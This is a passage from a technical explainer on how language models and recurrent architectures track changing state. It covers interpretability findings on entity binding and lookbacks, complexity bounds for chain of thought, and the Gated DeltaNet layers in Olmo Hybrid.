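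| Algorithm | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative: parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity-associative: the rest | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the associative algorithm, position 4 holds the product of the first four updates after layer 2, and the last position reads it from there, so restoring only the first three positions would have no effect. Probes should give the same numbers, because they measure how many positions already hold their own correct state. After layer 2, for example, the first four positions hold their correct states in the associative algorithm, and the first three do in the sequential one.

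### Two learned algorithms

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Patching and probing gave the same classification for every model. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm, nor of the parallel one, even with three cups.

In the parity-associative models, some heads in the early layers attended mainly to odd rearrangements, which a model has to count to determine parity. One head in a three-cup model gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the corresponding associative model did so at more than 4% of lengths. At around the second layer, a probe on a parity-associative model gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as we'd expect if the model represented only the parity at that point,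 because three of the six possible orders are odd and three are even.

This is strong evidence that both groups join longer and longer stretches, but weaker evidence about what they compute in doing so. Li and colleagues point out that a model could match these signatures without running the algorithm. They also leave open how the parity-associative models combine the part of the state that parity doesn't cover. In a five-cup model, the vectors formed four clusters that depended on where the first object was, which leaves most of the arrangement unexplained. The attention patterns of associative models looked like the expected trees, but with extra and crossing branches.

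The associative models generally handled longer sequences better. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong.

### What decides which algorithm a model learns

Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data sometimes produced different algorithms. Architecture and starting weights had a larger influence, and model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one otherwise.

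Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would normally have learned the associative one. Models with random starting weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents where certain rearrangements tended to occur together. Documents of uniformly random rearrangements had no such effect, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

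Early in training, parity-associative models learn the parity for all 100 positions before they learn the order, whereas associative models improve on both together. A shortcut that lowers the loss early can therefore leave a model with a solution that generalises less well.

### Boards and variables in other small models

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, in which each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes it as an eight-layer decoder with 25.3 million parameters that learned to predict the next move from 20 million random legal games. The model receives only the list of moves, but linear probes can read the contents of the board's squares from its vectors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that this works if discs are labeled "current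 player" and "opponent" instead of "black" and "white".

A game can last 60 moves, so a model with eight layers cannot build the board by applying one move per layer. The vectors at each move represent the board, so the model must compute it by combining many moves in parallel.

The model represents many squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates three training signals that can produce a feature. A feature can develop at a position because it helps with the next prediction, because later positions read it through attention and benefit from it, or because the model applies the same weights at every position, including others where the feature is useful.

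For squares that did not affect the next move, the direct signal's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two contributions were positive. The model also represented these squares less accurately than squares that did affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain why other researchers had found OthelloGPT's board representation fragile, especially when they compared boards that allow the same next moves.

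*Assign and Add* (2026) analyzes a small transformer that reads the values of several variables and then adds two of them. In the first layer, each number's position receives information identifying the variable before it, and the equals sign's position receives the names of the two variables in the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign's position attends to the numbers whose variable names match, as an induction head would, and the MLP adds them. Matching names alone would not identify the latest value of a variable that had been assigned several.

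### How pretrained models bind entities to attributes

Pretrained models face a similar matching problem in ordinary language, for example when a story puts a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S. To say what is in Box S, a model has to match each object to its box, which researchers call binding. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) builds on Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models add a shared vector, called a binding ID, to the vectors of a box and its object. "R" and "rabbit" share one binding ID, and "S" and "sock" share another.

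Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced the heads that use such information in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code. Retrieving an object takes four steps:

1. In early layers, heads at the box's label in the description record where its object comes in the order of the story.
2. Heads at the box's label in the question attend to the earlier label and copy this record.
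3. Heads at the last token copy it from the label in the question.
4. In later layers, other heads at the last token use the record to attend to the object itself and raise its probability.

If a later sentence puts a new object into the box, the model uses a similar chain. Most of the heads in the first two steps are different, but they carry the record in the same directions of the residual stream.

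### Following a lookback through one story

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of retrieval in more detail. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains and ends with "Answer:". "Belief" here means what a character thinks, not a probability distribution over hidden states. Unless the story says otherwise, the characters cannot see each other's actions, so if the prompt asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the correct answer would be "unknown".

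One mechanism is the lookback, in which the model copies a piece of reference information to two positions. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier position that also holds some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position where the model uses that content. An attention head at the later position matches the pointer in its query with the address in a key, then fetches the payload through its OV circuit.

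Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the answer with two lookbacks. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" mark each as the second of its kind. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds copies of these two marks as an address, along with a payload that marks coffee as the second drink. The same two marks also move from the question to the final colon, where they form the pointer. The first lookback uses this pointer to bring the payload to the colon, where it stays in layers 34 to 52. The payload then serves as the pointer for the second lookback, which fetches the word "coffee" between layers 52 and 56.

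No single head has been shown to follow either pointer. Prakash and colleagues compared the query matrices of all heads with the directions that carry the second pointer and found that heads in later layers aligned most closely. This alignment shows which heads could read the pointer, but not which ones the answer depends on.

The evidence for the pointers comes from patching. The table shows how the answer changes from "coffee" when the researchers replace different vectors with those from an alternative story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea.

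| Vectors replaced | Taken from | Layers | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| final colon | alternative story | 34–52 | beer |
| final colon | alternative story | after 56 | tea |
| both drinks | original story with its two sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | beer |
| names and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | alternative story | 20–34 | beer |

The first row is the most convincing, because "beer" is not the correct answer to either prompt. In the alternative story, the colon holds the mark "first drink", and in the original story the first drink is beer. If the patch had carried over the alternative story's answer, the model would have said "tea", as it does after layer 56. In the last row, the drinks' vectors have to stay fixed. Otherwise the change would reach both the pointer and the address, and they would still match.

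A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which allow Bob to know about the coffee. Patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23 gives Bob this knowledge, as does patching the question and answer after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers have to patch both, which is consistent with a pointer having to match an address. They suspect the payload identifies the character Bob can see, but they can't confirm this using a story with only two characters.

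Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories for which the model answered correctly, so the lookbacks explain only its correct answers. Smaller models often fail at the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% on stories in which the characters can't see each other and 31% when the story specified who could see whom. The stories never refill a container, so they belong to the write-once level, the easiest in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*.

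### Do models update a state or gather events when asked?

If the contents of a box change, a model could compute the new state immediately, or it could combine the relevant events from the text only when a question arrives.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why the first approach suits transformers badly. Updating the state one step at a time uses up layers and leaves each new state deeper in the model, where the early layers at later positions can't read it. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, then said he was very likely to find a cash machine there. They add that newer models are much less prone to this error.

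Tang and colleagues looked for both approaches in stories with seven boxes, where later sentences put objects in, remove them or move them. They trained one set of probes at the last token before the answer to predict which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the story, these probes were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% by chance. Other probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. That box's earlier contents did not show up in earlier layers either, as they would if the model applied the changes one layer at a time.

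A failed linear probe can't prove that information is missing, since the model might store it nonlinearly or spread it over several positions, but patching also suggests that it is missing. Oh and Demberg added an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R. If Gemma-2-9B updated all the boxes at once, patching its vector at the end of that sentence should affect answers about every box. The patch mainly affected answers about one box, while patching at the final colon had a stronger effect for all of them. The model seems to keep the original bindings and use the swap to redirect the look-up, so that a question about Box R leads to the ID of Box S and then to the sock originally in Box S.

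Gathering events in this way can produce strange errors. Tang and colleagues found that when a sentence describes removing an object from a box, the model marks the object with a "remove tag". Probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box's number, more accurately at the number. But erasing it there had no effect on the removed object, while erasing it at the name made the model list the object again. The model therefore seems to suppress the object everywhere, not just in one box.

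The original test stories could not show this because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote new stories in which suppressing an object everywhere would give a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
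| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59–74% of the errors in the first two kinds of story, but it helped less in the third kind, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The corrections are good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict errors that nobody had tested for.

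The small models seem to contradict these findings, since the models of Li and colleagues and OthelloGPT have a state at every position. But their training requires an up-to-date state at every position, either as the target itself or to predict a legal move. In the box stories, a model doesn't need the contents of the boxes until it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference, that a model can find the relevant events without keeping a running state because their sentences name the objects that change. These experiments don't separate the two explanations. None of the models appears to apply updates strictly one after another.

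Accuracy alone can't show which mechanism a model uses either. *WMIP* (2026) asked 18 models for the value of an item after its first, second or third update, and average accuracy fell from 53% to 36% and then 30%. Accuracy could decline this way if a model confuses events when it gathers them, or if it makes a mistake in some of its updates. Five of the models also cut off most of their responses.

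### What the methods can establish

A probe's results depend on the position it reads, because the causal mask hides later tokens. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) trained probes to recognise a variable's role in a program, such as holding the most recent value. The code that determines the role often comes after the variable's name. When the researchers edited this code, probes at the name detected the change in role with 50–59% accuracy, compared with 79–92% at the end of the statement. A probe's failure at one position is therefore little evidence that the model lacks the information elsewhere.

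A probe may be able to read information from a model's layers before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested this on short Python programs with one-digit answers. At each layer, they used a probe to try to read the answer from the vector at the last position. They also copied that vector into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the first layer at which both tests gave the right answer came an average of 10.7 layers after the probe's first success, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth.

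This gap can't be negative, because the later point also requires the probe to be right. In 74% of programs, though, the probe succeeded no later than the other test, which the definition does not guarantee. The second test may underestimate the model, because later layers can normally attend to the code again. Chen and colleagues used the two tests to compare loops with the same calculations written out line by line. Probes could read the answer at similar depths in both versions, but the versions differed later, as the answer became usable.

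Patching shows that a vector affects the answer, but what that effect means depends on the layer. *MetaOthello* (2026) rotated the internal vectors of an Othello model to translate between versions of the game. At the last layer, this worked well early in a game but less well later. According to the paper, a change at that layer only relabels the output and cannot redo the calculation that led to it. For state tracking, the most informative patches are like the one that produced "beer", where the proposed mechanism predicts an answer that neither input would give.

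Removing heads can also give misleading results because other heads may compensate, as Kamath and colleagues suspect happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Oh and Demberg found that 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B were enough for 89% accuracy on the swap task. Random sets of the same size reached 34%, which is about chance with three objects to choose from. The set of 38 included none of the heads they had identified as writing the original binding information, possibly because the residual stream already contained it. A circuit found this way is nearly sufficient for the task but may leave out parts that the full model uses.

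Attention patterns are the weakest evidence of the three. When Oh and Demberg changed the binding IDs in the keys of the box labels, the heads' attention shifted towards the wrong box, but the answer barely changed. Changing the keys of the objects shifted both the attention and the answer. The same thing happened in two Llama models, so a clear shift in attention need not affect a model's answer.

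The mechanisms also vary between models. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the binding ID in the query redirected attention, and changing the keys to match cancelled the effect, as expected if the model compares IDs. In the Llama models, changing the keys had a far larger effect than changing the query, and the two changes did not cancel out. Model size also matters. Llama-3.1-70B almost never lost track of an object that returned to a box, while CodeLlama-13B did so in most cases.

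Prakash and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, so some of this work extends to large models. It is less clear whether pretrained models ever join updates in pairs, as the small models do, and Li and colleagues leave the question open for situations described in ordinary language. The box stories can't be used to settle it, because they either name the objects that change or, in the main swap experiments, contain only one swap.

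## What changes when a model writes intermediate steps or gains recurrent layers?

A decoder that answers immediately can apply only a limited number of updates in sequence because its number of layers is fixed. A model can perform more steps in sequence by writing the state down after each update, by running more layers on longer inputs, or by using recurrent layers, which pass a state directly from one position to the next.

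### Three swaps, written out

Suppose the shell game starts with the row ABCDE and swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3. Each possible row is a single token, and the prompt lists the three swaps followed by the starting row. The model then writes a chain of thought with one row per swap.

| Position | Row there | Position the head reads | Swap found | Row the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
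| 4 | ABCDE | 1 | 1-2 | BACDE |
| 5 | BACDE | 2 | 2-5 | BECDA |
| 6 | BECDA | 3 | 1-3 | CEBDA |

At position 4, a head reads the first swap from three positions back. An MLP applies this swap to the row at position 4, and the model writes BACDE. The new row becomes the input at position 5, where the same head reads the next swap, again from three positions back.

When a model writes out the state after each swap, each step takes one look-up and one update, however many swaps came before. The written token enters at the first layer, so the state doesn't move deeper into the model with each update. Over a hundred tokens, gpt-oss-120b can chain up to 3,600 attention steps, instead of the 36 in a single forward pass.

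When a model writes intermediate steps, only the token it writes passes from the last layer back to the first. In gpt-oss-120b, one token carries at most 17.6 bits. That is enough for the shell game, which needs seven bits, but a state that needs more than 17.6 bits would take several tokens.

### What a given number of steps makes possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates the number of tokens a transformer writes to the running time of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. If a Turing machine solves a problem in $t(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, a transformer can solve it by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens, taking at most $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

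| Tokens written | What a decoder of fixed size can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to $\log n$ | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to $n$ | the state of any finite automaton, and some harder problems |
| up to a fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads its input once, so the third row covers every kind of finite state tracking, including the five-cup game. If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps cannot simulate every finite automaton.

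The constructions assume average-hard attention and numbers whose bit count grows with the logarithm of the total length, including the tokens the model writes. They also need normalisation that can act on a chosen part of the residual stream. The Turing machine simulation further requires that no head can attend to its own position. The upper limits hold without these architectural assumptions.

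Merrill and Sabharwal originally showed only that logarithmically many tokens keep a transformer within L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report the tighter limit of TC0, which holds because a short chain has few possible versions. If a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would write next, and keep the only chain that passes. For $c \log_2 n$ such tokens there are $n^c$ chains, which is still polynomial in $n$.

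### Do the constructions survive low precision?

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction has to compare counts computed at different positions. A count of 3 is represented as 3/10 by an average over 10 positions, but as 3/20 by an average over 20. They pair the average with $1/i$, where $i$ is the number of positions, and normalise the vector $(x, y, -x, -y)$. Both (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) then become (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the counts are equal.

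But near misses score almost as high. For counts of 64 and 65, the dot product is about 0.99999997, which rounds to 1 in standard 32-bit precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) notes that rounding can break constructions of this type at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

They avoid the problem by writing position numbers in binary, with one entry of the residual stream per digit, so 17 entries are enough to number 131,072 positions. Any two positions differ in at least one digit, which keeps the correct position's attention score clearly above the others. Their transformer uses ordinary softmax attention, rounds its activations and attention weights, and writes about one token per step of the Turing machine. By their calculation, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to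 around $10^{38}$ tokens.

In exchange, the model's depth and width must increase with the logarithm of the longest computation it handles, so a single set of weights doesn't work for every length. This construction matches real models much better than one with a fixed number of layers and ever more precise numbers.

Brösamle and Eckstein also study models that periodically write a summary, discard everything before it and continue from it. The required model size then depends on how much memory the computation uses rather than how long it runs. They trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku. Models that used summaries to keep the context short reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the whole chain failed beyond a certain length. Making those models larger helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference,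 as the new construction would suggest.

### How short can the chain be?

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each head reads one position.

| Task | Minimum tokens, up to a constant factor | Shortest chain they construct |
|---|---|---|
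| parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$: the parity after each bit |
| middle digit of a product of two $N$-digit binary numbers | $N$ | $N \log N$ |
| median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$: the lower half in order |
| path in a directed graph with $V$ vertices and $E$ edges | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$: a breadth-first search |

The proof for parity starts like Hahn's earlier proof for this kind of attention, by fixing a small share of the input bits so that each vector at an input position depends on at most a constant number $c$ of the remaining bits. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, fixing about $cHL$ more bits determines one written token, so fixing about $cHLm$ bits determines a chain of $m$ tokens. If $m$ is much smaller than $N$, some bits are still free after the chain and the answer are determined. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for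 some inputs.

For a finite automaton, a transformer of this type needs either no written tokens or a number proportional to the input length. The shell game is in the second group.

Filler tokens are no substitute for written intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues prove that a chain of only dots would have to grow faster than any power of $N$ to compute parity, and dots helped little in their experiments.

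It is unclear how much of this applies to softmax attention. The bounds are worst-case, and the one for parity cannot hold for softmax transformers in general, since Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer one that computes parity without intermediate steps. For the five-cup game at logarithmic precision, we know only that the chain must grow faster than $\log n$ if TC0 differs from NC1.

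Trained models behaved more as the hard-attention theory predicts. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits and let them write only every $k$-th intermediate result. Training succeeded up to about $k = 3$. The layers can evidently compute a few updates per token, which shortens the chain by a constant factor.

### Can training find this solution?

Writing intermediate steps gives a model a much simpler function to learn. Flipping any one of 500 bits changes their parity, but if the model writes the running parity after each bit, each new value depends only on the previous value and the next bit. Amiri and colleagues report that this removes much of the fragility that Hahn and Rofin found in transformers that compute parity directly.

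Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that gradient descent can find such a solution. In their task, each clause applies an update to a named variable. For a ball that starts at position 1 in the shell game, the prompt would contain the starting value $a = 1$ and the clauses

$$b = \text{swap}_{12}(a), \qquad c = \text{swap}_{25}(b), \qquad d = \text{swap}_{13}(c).$$

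The model writes $b = 2$, then $c = 5$, then $d = 5$. Each step requires the latest answer and the clause that uses that answer's variable. Huang and colleagues prove that training concentrates attention on these two places, and their experiments show the same pattern.

How well the learned method extends to longer problems depends on how many updates lead from one state to another. If there is exactly one for every pair of states, as when turning the hand of a clock, training on short problems is enough to solve far longer ones. The guaranteed length is $d^{c}$ for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, where $d$ is the length of the longest problem in the setting. In the shell game, many updates move the ball between the same two positions. With five cups, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move it from position 1 to position 2. This makes attention less concentrated, and the guarantee covers only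 lengths up to a constant multiple of the training length.

Self-training can extend this range. The model solves problems of twice the length, trains on its own written solutions, and repeats. After a number of rounds proportional to $\log d$, it can solve problems of length $d$. In the experiments, several rounds raised accuracy on the five-cup task to that of the clock task.

This was the first proof that gradient descent can train a constant-depth transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem by writing intermediate steps. It covers a one-layer model without positional encoding, and the training data for short problems includes every correct step. The variable names also identify the next clause. The proof is therefore good evidence that models can learn to track state through written steps when given suitable examples, but it doesn't show how reliably they learn this from ordinary text.

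A model can also write down a state and then fail to use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number and answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model chose 42 in its written reasoning but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

### Letting depth grow with the input

A model can avoid writing anything if it has enough layers to join updates in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that

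$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough to track any finite automaton over $n$ updates. A looped version repeats the same block of eight layers and uses $8\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$ in total, but a single set of weights then works at every length.

By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 36 layers can handle 128 updates, and 131,072 updates take 73 layers. This is more than the one layer per round in the construction by Liu and colleagues, which leaves out residual connections and relies on unusual position vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the residual connections and need no special position vectors, though they assume average-hard attention and a slightly modified normalisation.

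Logarithmically many layers help where logarithmically many written tokens don't, because each extra layer updates the vectors at all $n$ positions and can double the stretch of the sequence that every position covers. An extra token adds one position and feeds only a few bits back to the first layer.

The same paper shows that transformers with logarithmic depth can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one vertex to another. For 128 vertices, the construction needs only 32 layers, but it is further from practice because it also needs about two million blank input tokens as working space and some heads without a causal mask.

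Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary, non-looped transformers on the even rearrangements of five cups, with sequences of up to 1,024 updates. For each depth, they took the best run and found the longest prefix at which it was still at least 95% accurate. With $d$ layers and width 512, the results fit

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 ,$$

so each doubling of the length took about five more layers, close to the four in the theorem. According to this fit, 24 layers reach about 310 updates. Width was a poor substitute. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven updates. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of around $2^{49}$ to match the one with 24 layers.

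### Why many recurrent models have the same limit

In a recurrent layer, the state moves sideways instead of up the layers. LSTMs and other older recurrent networks update it with a nonlinear function, one token at a time. Newer designs, including state-space models, use a linear update instead:

$$h_t = G_t\, h_{t-1} + u_t .$$

The model computes the matrix $G_t$ and the vector $u_t$ from the current input. Two consecutive updates combine into one of the same form, with matrix $G_2 G_1$ and vector $G_2 u_1 + u_2$. During training, the model can therefore combine updates in pairs and process the whole text in parallel.

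But a sideways connection isn't enough to track the cups. In 2024, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that the state-space models S4 and Mamba compute only functions in TC0. In Mamba, $G_t$ is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier. Writing out the recurrence gives a sum over earlier inputs, each scaled by a product of ordinary numbers, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute such products and sums. In S4, $G$ is the same at every position, so the effect of an input depends only on how long ago it came. In both designs, the matrices give the same product in any order, so their product can't directly represent a sequence of swaps, whose result depends on their order.

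The sign of the multipliers matters too. Parity needs only one number as its state, which starts at 1. The state is multiplied by −1 when the input bit is 1 and by +1 when it is 0. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and finally −1, which means the number of ones is odd.

Many designs allow only multipliers of zero or more. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, prove that with fixed precision, diagonal models of this kind can't even tell whether a string of identical letters has even length. If the input repeats, the change from one step to the next never reverses its sign:

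$$h_t - h_{t-1} = g\,(h_{t-1} - h_{t-2}) , \qquad g \ge 0 .$$

Each number in the state therefore keeps rising or keeps falling until it settles, since it can take only finitely many values. This means the model cannot produce an answer that alternates forever. A fixed matrix that moves entries around a cycle can produce one, but it counts positions rather than ones in the input, so it does not compute parity.

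### The Gated DeltaNet update

Gated DeltaNet keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use the version

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,\big(I - 2\beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad\qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t .$$

The key $k_t$, a vector of length one, works as an address, and the value $v_t$ is new content to store there. The query $q_t$ reads from the memory. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the model computes both from the current input. To see what the update does at the address $k_t$, multiply the new memory by $k_t$:

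$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t (1 - 2\beta_t)\, S_{t-1} k_t + v_t .$$

If $\beta_t$ is close to 0, the old content stays and the new content adds to it. At $\beta_t = \tfrac12$ the old content disappears, and as $\beta_t$ approaches 1 it changes sign. Content at addresses orthogonal to $k_t$ fades only by the factor $\alpha_t$.

The factor $1 - 2\beta_t$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets. The original Gated DeltaNet has $\beta_t$ in place of $2\beta_t$, so this eigenvalue is never negative. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) introduced the extension to negative values.

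A negative eigenvalue is what makes a swap possible. Let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $v = 0$. At the two extremes, the original and extended matrices are

$$I - kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\qquad I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The original matrix replaces the contents of two memory slots with their average, so the memory no longer records which was where. The extended matrix swaps their contents instead. With five slots, the memory can hold the row ABCDE and follow the shell game directly, one swap per token. The product of matrices for different swaps can depend on their order, as the game requires.

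An exact swap needs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to equal 1. Their definition lets them approach 1 but never reach it, although a computer will round a value to 1 if it is close enough. Each update can also perform only one swap, but rearranging five cups may take four.

### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues tested this design at the scale of a real language model. They started from Olmo 3, a transformer whose attention layers are three-quarters sliding-window layers, which read only recent tokens. In Olmo Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues replace the sliding-window layers, so three recurrent layers alternate with one full attention layer. The two models are nearly the same size (6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters) and share largely the same training recipe, with about six trillion tokens of pretraining.

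Separate models were trained on short programs to study state tracking. One task is to follow variables through a series of reassignments, and another is to look up a bit in a long list. A combined task is to apply swaps to a set of pointers and then use one of them to look up a bit.

| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| following variables | falls quickly with length | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
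| looking up a bit | nearly perfect | 68% with 128 bits | perfect |
| both together | gets worse with length | gets worse with length | nearly perfect |

The models needed negative eigenvalues to track variables. Without them, the purely recurrent model scored 22% after 128 updates and the hybrid scored 36%, where guessing gives 20%. On the combined task, removing them lowered the hybrid's score to 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

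Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve the combined task at every length, while a recurrent model with bounded memory cannot. A transformer cannot either, if TC0 differs from NC1. The hybrid needs to change layer type only once. It can either track the pointers and then look up the bit, or look up all the bits and then swap them.

On ordinary language, Olmo Hybrid learned faster than Olmo 3, matching its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The table gives base-model scores after a further stage of training on selected data. The last two rows show scores on RULER, a long-context benchmark, after both models had their context windows extended by the same method.

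| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| science, multiple choice | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| other subjects, multiple choice | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| general question answering | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The released hybrid scored 85.0 on the longest RULER test, but it used a different extension method, so the architecture doesn't account for the whole improvement. After instruction training with Olmo 3's recipe, the hybrid stayed ahead on knowledge but fell behind on hard mathematics, scoring 10.1 against 23.5 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Merrill and colleagues expect that training data adapted to the hybrid would help.

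An ablation by Merrill and colleagues gives little evidence that better state tracking explains the hybrid's gains on ordinary text, although they argue that a more expressive model can learn more of the many small tasks in its training data. At a billion parameters, the hybrid's error on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tasks was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues, which let it flip a state, and 0.667 without them. The transformer's error was 0.682, so the hybrid's advantage at this scale doesn't come from the ability to flip a state. That ability also didn't carry over to state tracking in the pretrained 7-billion-parameter hybrid, which scored at chance on the swap problems in StateBench.

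### What each approach costs

Writing intermediate steps is the slowest option, because each token takes another pass through the model and the passes must run one after another. The written rows also share the context window with the input. If each swap took one input token and one written token, gpt-oss-120b's window of 131,072 tokens would fit about 65,000 swaps. A wrong row also makes every later row wrong. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a thousand steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

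Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning "a cop out" for inferences that people make without deliberation, such as which kind of bank a man with a fishing pole is going to. Extra layers let the model make such inferences without writing them out, but every token has to pass through those layers, even if it doesn't need them. A looped model can vary how many times it repeats its layers, but each state still depends on layers below it, so any fixed number of repeats will eventually be too few.

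Recurrent layers have no such limit on length. Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking a state with an arbitrary update rule requires a recurrence that can't be computed in parallel during training. Gated DeltaNet can be trained in parallel because it uses only linear updates, which are enough for the shell game but not for every possible rule.

The main weakness of a recurrent layer such as Gated DeltaNet is exact recall. With 32,000 tokens in the context, one full attention layer with Olmo 3's dimensions stores 512 mebibytes of keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about one mebibyte, however long the input is. Each Gated DeltaNet head uses keys with 96 entries, so at most 96 keys can be at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, some overlap, and writing a value under one disturbs the values stored under the keys it overlaps.

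Rounding errors can also build up in the recurrent memory. Olmo Hybrid often generated text faster than Olmo 3, but its scores fell sharply unless the researchers turned off some software optimisations, which removed much or all of its speed advantage. When they stored the memory in 32-bit numbers, they could turn one of those optimisations, compilation, back on and still get similar scores.
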